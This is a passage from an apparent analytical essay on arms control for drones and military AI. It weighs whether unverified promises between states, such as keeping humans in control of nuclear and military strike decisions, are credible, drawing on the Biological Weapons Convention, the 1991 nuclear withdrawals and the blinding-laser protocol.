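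Small drones are nearly impossible to count. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries, which Russia discovered only when the cabin roofs opened. Adding a guidance module can also make a remotely controlled drone partly autonomous without changing the total number of drones. Numerical limits therefore suit large, expensive systems, whose loss would also be most likely to start a war.

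### Whether promises help without inspections

Unchecked promises have a mixed record. More than 100 countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence only in 1992.

In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced within eight days of each other that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from ships and army units. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The United States carried out its part and Russia much of its own, although American officials have since complained that Russia didn't finish. Both governments wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway, Moscow partly because it feared losing control of them as the Soviet Union fell apart.

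The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either, and it seems to have held. Such lasers were never especially useful, since an army that can aim at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot the soldier instead. Countries appear to keep unchecked promises when they would gain little by breaking them.

By that standard, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is more credible than it looks. Neither president has much reason to let a computer start a nuclear war, so each can believe the other without inspections. A promise to keep people in control of air defences would be much less credible, because a captain whose ship could be destroyed within half a minute has a strong reason to break it. Bessent's "major military actions" falls between these cases. A large planned strike can usually wait for a general's approval, so that part of the promise is easy to keep, but a fast exchange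 between ships would create the same pressure to break it as air defence.

A promise can also change a country's own behaviour, because lawyers, engineers and officers who want a working stop control can cite it when somebody proposes leaving the control out to save money. In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Among other things, they agree to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Nobody inspects whether they do, and neither Russia nor China has joined, but officials in the countries that endorsed the declaration can still cite it.

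A government might endanger itself by relying on a promise its rival isn't keeping. A cheater can easily agree that humans should be "involved", just as it can easily send a coded reply to a halt signal. If Washington and Beijing wanted the Shenzhen understanding to influence what captains do, they could put it in writing and define "major". Each could also add a measure the other can see, such as a drone-free buffer around its ships or a yearly demonstration that its drones obey a recall.
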